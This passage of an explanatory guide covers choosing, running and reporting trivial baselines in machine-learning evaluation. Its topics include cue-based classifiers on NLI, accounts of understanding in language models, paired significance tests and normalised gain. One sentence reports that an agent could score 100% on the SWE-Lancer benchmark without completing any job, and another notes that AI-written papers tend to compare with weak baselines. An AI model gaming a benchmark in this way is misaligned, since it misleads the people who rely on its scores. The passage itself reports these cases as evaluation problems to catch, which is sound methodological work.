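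The models might also have memorized MNLI's answers during pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 316 new items from Wikipedia sentences written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", all seven models tested kept more of their lead on the items written to avoid the cues. Memorization cannot explain this pattern, because no model had seen the items.

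The new items also come from another source, and an old cue no longer works on them. A word-count classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right but only 41.9% of the items written without the cues. The language models got 93% to 98% of that second set right when the sentences were intact, so they can draw these inferences without the familiar cues. The items were easy, however. The researchers kept only those on which the volunteers' labels matched the intended answer, and the classifier's 41.9% suggests that a few cues remained.

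Background knowledge can also keep accuracy high when text is missing. On yes/no questions about biomedicine, the models kept 64% to 89% of their lead over chance without seeing the evidence. A word-count classifier given only the questions could not beat the majority baseline, so the models probably knew many of the answers.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding", and they regard understanding as a matter of degree. They are right about a score on its own, but a score of 95% on fresh items where a cue-based classifier gets 42% is considerably better evidence of understanding than 89% on MNLI. The model may still have relied on cues that the classifier did not use.

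### If understanding is only the reliable use of many cues

A sceptic may reply that people also judge reviews by words such as "awful", and that perhaps understanding a text is just using many cues and seldom making mistakes. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) distinguishes views of understanding as reliability from views of it as representation, and the sceptic holds a reliability view.

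Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turn that view into a definition. They describe a subject by a set of questions and how often each comes up. A system understands the subject if its average score exceeds a pass mark, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, say, less than once in 1,000 questions. In their view, looking inside the system adds nothing to what its answers show. They judged that language models then met this standard only for narrow subjects, such as capital cities.

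Baselines matter under this definition too. The keyword rule passes on the 100 reviews, but it labels "not bad at all" negative, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham require the question set to include natural rephrasings. A benchmark that can be answered from one word is a poor sample of the subject, and researchers find this out when a simple baseline scores well. The definition also requires far more evidence than most benchmarks provide. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of answers are ridiculous, a tester needs about 3,000 random questions with no ridiculous answers.

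The harder objection is that good answers might come from the wrong kind of process. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Under a purely behavioural definition, it understands whatever its table covers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) hold instead that understanding means grasping connections, and that researchers can look for such connections inside a model. They distinguish having a concept, keeping track of facts about the world, and finding a principle that unifies many facts.

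"Many cues" is also ambiguous. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, observe that almost anything counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. They described invented languages to five models without examples, and chose rules that went against common patterns in ordinary text. Each rule was followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. This is evidence against the claim that models only reproduce words that tend to occur together, but Zimmerman and colleagues do not take it as evidence of humanlike understanding.

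A single model can also combine a shortcut with a richer representation of its task. Beckmann and Queloz discuss Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. Researchers found a representation of the current position in its activations. When they changed a disc in that representation, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on this representation and switch to simpler rules. A crude baseline could therefore easily match the model on a test of only final moves, even though the model tracks the board for most of the game.

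## Choosing, running and reporting the baselines

Most trivial baselines take minutes to run, and researchers can run those that need only the labels before training a model. If always answering "no" already scores 95%, they can still change the metric or collect more positive cases without having to redo any training.

### A running order

*Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* (Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing medical models with uninformed guessing, such as always predicting the majority class, with the standard statistical method for the problem, and with whatever doctors use now. The table covers the simplest of these comparisons. Researchers can work through each row from left to right.

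| Task | Ignoring the input | Using something crude | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | majority label; random labels in the training proportions; for two labels, the Dutch Draw | text length, a keyword rule, then TF-IDF with logistic regression | a model that sees only part of the input |
| Regression | training mean for squared error, training median for absolute error | last known value; average for the same person or group | a linear model |
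| Answers graded by a language model | an empty answer; one fixed answer to every question | an answer that lists every option | a judge that always gives the same verdict |
| Agent tasks | do-nothing agent; random permitted actions | a fixed script | separate scores for tasks where nothing should change |

Some researchers object that baselines like those in the first column are too weak to be informative. When they are, a stronger constant often helps. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, predicted people's daily stress and happiness from their phones' location data. Their models easily beat a constant that was the same for everyone, but not a constant chosen for each person, such as that person's usual mood. On one dataset, the personal constant was wrong about stress on 29.2% of days and the model on 29.1%.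 For some mood measures, guessing each person's average explains over 80% of the variance, so a model can have a high $R^2$ without detecting any change in anyone's mood.

In an extreme case from the thermal comfort replication, one participant answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. The model trained on that person's data was right 224 times, one fewer than if it had always predicted "no change", and it missed every request for a warmer or cooler room.

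When a dataset has repeated measurements from each person, the person's last known value is another simple prediction. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared such rules on seven health datasets. The last value was the best simple rule on four, and the person's past average was the best on three. These rules sometimes matched or beat the machine-learning models, though the models used default settings and might have improved with tuning.

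Even the weakest baseline can expose a broken test. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, without completing any of them. Their checklist for agent benchmarks includes checking whether an agent could pass by guessing or by listing all possible answers.

The same checklist calls for evidence that a language model used as a judge is accurate and consistent and agrees with people. That evidence needs a baseline too. If people accept 85% of the answers, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with them 85% of the time.

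### Equal terms for both sides

The model and the baseline should be scored on the same test cases with the same metric, and neither should learn anything from the test labels. A majority baseline should therefore predict the most common label in the training data. *ViSTA* (2026), which tests language models on questions about patients' medical records over time, does this well. In each category of four-choice questions, its baseline always gives the letter that was most often right in training. It averaged 25.55%, against 25% for random guessing, and ranged from 21% to 30.5% across categories. With 200 test questions per category, chance alone could produce that spread. Choosing the most common correct letter in the test questions would have guaranteed at least 25% in every category and overstated the baseline's performance.

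If researchers tune the model's cut-off on validation data, they should also tune the cut-off of a word-count baseline. SMOTE, a popular method for imbalanced data, adds artificial examples of the rare class, each placed between two real ones. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) compared it with leaving the data unchanged, using 106 datasets and six kinds of model. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the comparisons on the geometric mean of the two classes' recalls, which depends on the cut-off, but in 49.7% on AUROC, which does not. Most of its apparent benefit therefore probably came from predicting the rare class more often, which lowering the cut-off also does without adding artificial examples.

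Tuning effort is harder to equalise. In 35 of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues audited, researchers chose settings for their own method using results on the evaluation data. One method's score was the best of 294 configurations, compared with the best of two for SMOTE. Trying more configurations gives a method more chances to score well by luck, and the expected-maximum baseline described earlier corrects for this only for random guessing. In a fair comparison, both methods get a similar search budget and the test set isn't used to choose settings. Constant predictors have nothing to tune, so a model with default settings that loses to one may only need better settings. This caveat applies to the thermal comfort replication, which ran its models untuned.

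Claims about speed need further conditions. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. A standard solver can also run faster if it computes a coarser answer, so they require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also require the standard solver to be an efficient one.

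Fine-tuning the same model with a different random seed can change its score by several points, as it did for BERT on the argument task. Researchers should report the average and spread over several seeds, and do the same for any baseline whose training involves chance.

### Testing the difference

Suppose a fine-tuned transformer gets 430 of 500 test reviews right (86%) and a word-count baseline gets 410 (82%). Both read the same reviews, so their results can be paired:

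| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer right | 390 | 40 |
| Transformer wrong | 20 | 50 |

McNemar's test uses only the 60 reviews on which exactly one of them is right. If the two were equally accurate, each of those reviews would be as likely to favour the baseline as the transformer, like a coin flip. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction, is

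$$p = 2\sum_{k=40}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\frac{1}{2^{60}} \approx 0.013.$$

A difference this large would therefore be unusual if the two were equally good. A test that treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of reviews would give $p$ of about 0.08, because it ignores how often the two agree. Readers cannot calculate the paired result from the accuracies alone. If the transformer alone had been right on 90 reviews and the baseline alone on 70, the accuracies would still be 86% and 82%, but $p$ would be about 0.13. Papers that publish predictions for each test case let readers run the paired test themselves.

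McNemar's test works only for answers that are right or wrong, but the paired bootstrap also handles metrics such as macro-F1 and AUROC. A program draws 500 reviews at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and scores both predictors on the same draw. It records the difference between the scores and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval, which here runs from about 1 to 7 percentage points. Unlike a $p$-value, the interval shows how large the lead might be.

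Both methods assume that the cases are independent. If one person contributes 200 measurements, researchers should resample people instead of measurements. DeMasi and colleagues similarly calculated how much the model reduced each person's error compared with the personal constant. The average improvement was not significantly above zero in a permutation test for any of six comparisons. The largest improvement for yes/no predictions was 1.8 percentage points ($p = 0.24$). The datasets had only 15 and 31 usable participants, so the tests could have missed a small real benefit.

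A statistically significant difference can be on the wrong metric. Finley's forecasts and the constant "no tornado" forecast disagreed on 100 occasions, and the constant forecast was right on 72 of them. If the forecasts were independent, McNemar's test would give a $p$ below 0.0001 in favor of the constant forecast, even though accuracy was a poor way to judge tornado warnings. The test also accounts only for chance in the choice of test cases, so it doesn't replace training with several seeds.

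### Normalised gain

An AUROC of 0.52 is almost worthless, while an F1 of 0.52 on a rare class may be very good. Averaging the two makes little sense unless they share a scale. Normalised gain puts the baseline at 0 and the best possible score at 1:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}.$$

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare agents that must label millions of items on a small budget, for example by training a cheap model. If an agent gives no answer for an item, the scorer fills in an uninformative one. The baseline for each task is the score when every answer is filled in this way. It is an F1 of 0 for extracting product details and an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting AI-written text. For judging whether a product fits a search, the published gains imply a baseline macro-F1 of about 0.20. The ceiling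 is 1 for every task.

| | Product details | Search relevance | AI-text detection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3, score | 0.429 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.481 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra, score | 0.405 | 0.265 | 0.730 | 0.467 |
| GLM 5.3, gain | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra, gain | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

GLM 5.3 has the higher average score, but GPT 5.6 Terra has the higher average gain. GLM's raw average includes its 0.516 for AI-text detection, which is barely better than chance. Rescaling removes the credit for chance-level performance and doubles the value of every point above 0.5. It doesn't determine which model is better, because GLM still leads on two of the three tasks. For a company that only needs product details, the scores in the product-details column are more useful than either average.

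The gain also depends on the choice of baseline. The published baseline for search relevance uses filler answers drawn from the four labels with equal probability. Labels drawn at random in their true proportions would have an expected macro-F1 of 0.25, as shown earlier. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.248 on this task, which is 0.06 above the published baseline but slightly below the stronger one.

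Normalised gain becomes unreliable when the baseline and the ceiling are close. Suppose always giving the same answer scores 90%, and the ceiling is 93% because people disagree about the remaining cases. A model that scores 91% then has a gain of 0.33, and one that scores 92% has a gain of 0.67. On 500 test cases, the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, or more than 0.4 on the gain scale, so the difference between the two models could easily be luck even though one gain is twice the other. One such task can also distort an average over many. Finley's accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than that of always predicting "no tornado", but his normalised gain is −0.86.

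Percentage improvements over a baseline have the opposite weakness, because they become very large when the baseline is low. In the *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, some participants' scores rose by more than 3,500% on one dataset because the general model had done very badly for them. The median improvement for the same method was about 8%. Printing the raw score, baseline and ceiling beside any rescaled number lets readers spot both problems.

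### How often papers leave them out

None of the available surveys covers machine learning as a whole, but several cover single fields. DeMasi and colleagues reviewed studies that predicted mood or stress from sensor data. About half reported a constant baseline for the whole group, and only about 23% reported one for each person.

In the studies audited by Intharah and colleagues, the simplest baseline is to train on the data without resampling. Before 2010, 86% of studies included it, but since 2021 only 54% have. These percentages come from 14 and 24 hand-picked papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Only one of the 71 studies compared its methods against plain class weighting, another simple remedy for imbalance. Of the 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported it as the best overall. In the exception, which was also the only study with a preregistered protocol, the proposed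 method did no better than class weighting or no resampling.

Other surveys concern baselines that were included but too weak. McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of 76 papers claiming to beat a standard solver had used a slow one or compared at unequal accuracy. They reran ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, which beat the neural network in seven. The more impressive claims tended to come from the weaker comparisons. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025), a review of research on recognising emotions, found that 13 of 21 papers had left at least three better published models out of their comparison tables. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that many papers written by AI systems also compare mainly with older or easier baselines.

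Random methods are the most common baseline in research on testing chip designs, according to the *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (2025). Engineers already use random tests, and the code and data needed to rerun a competing method are often unavailable. The review cautions that a method that beats random testing on one design may not do so on another.

Intharah and colleagues attribute changes in practice to tools and reviewers. The share of studies without a significance test fell from 64% to 17% after a guide set out a procedure, a software package implemented it and reviewers came to expect it. Advice alone had much less effect. A paper recommending precision-recall curves for imbalanced data has more than 5,000 citations, but fewer than one study in ten reports the area under them. Software already makes trivial baselines easy to run, so the larger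 obstacle is probably that reviewers do not expect them.

Reporting checklists could change those expectations. In *REFORMS*, a 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to explain why their baselines are appropriate and to report details of tuning, uncertainty estimates and statistical tests. The baseline item doesn't mention a majority or mean predictor, so a reviewer may still have to request one.

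Researchers who find that a trivial baseline wins also need somewhere to publish. *The 5th Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2024) invited papers on "trivial baselines that work suspiciously well", along with failed replications and other negative results.

### Reporting a baseline, and acting on a tie

Baselines can be reported in little space. The study of people's eating environments gave random guessing and the majority label one column each. *ViSTA* put its two baselines in a small appendix table and summarised them in two sentences. A paper with 20 models and ten tasks can print the strongest trivial baseline as a single row and move the others to an appendix. The paper should also state which constant each task used, where the label frequencies came from and how the scorer handled undefined values.

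A model that matches a simple baseline may still be worth using. Vollmer and colleagues point out that the model might need less data and so cover more patients. They also question whether a small lead over a baseline is worth having. They cite a deep-learning system for hospital records that beat logistic regression by only 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC on three tasks, and ask whether that gain justifies the cost of building and maintaining the system.

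A model that ties with a baseline on the original test data may still be the better choice if it is more robust, meaning that it keeps its accuracy better on new data. The tie is no evidence of robustness, so researchers have to run both on new data, such as records from another hospital or posts from another website. HerBERT held up no better than word counts on macro-F1 when the texts came from a new source, but a toxicity probe held up much better than TF-IDF on texts with matched vocabulary.
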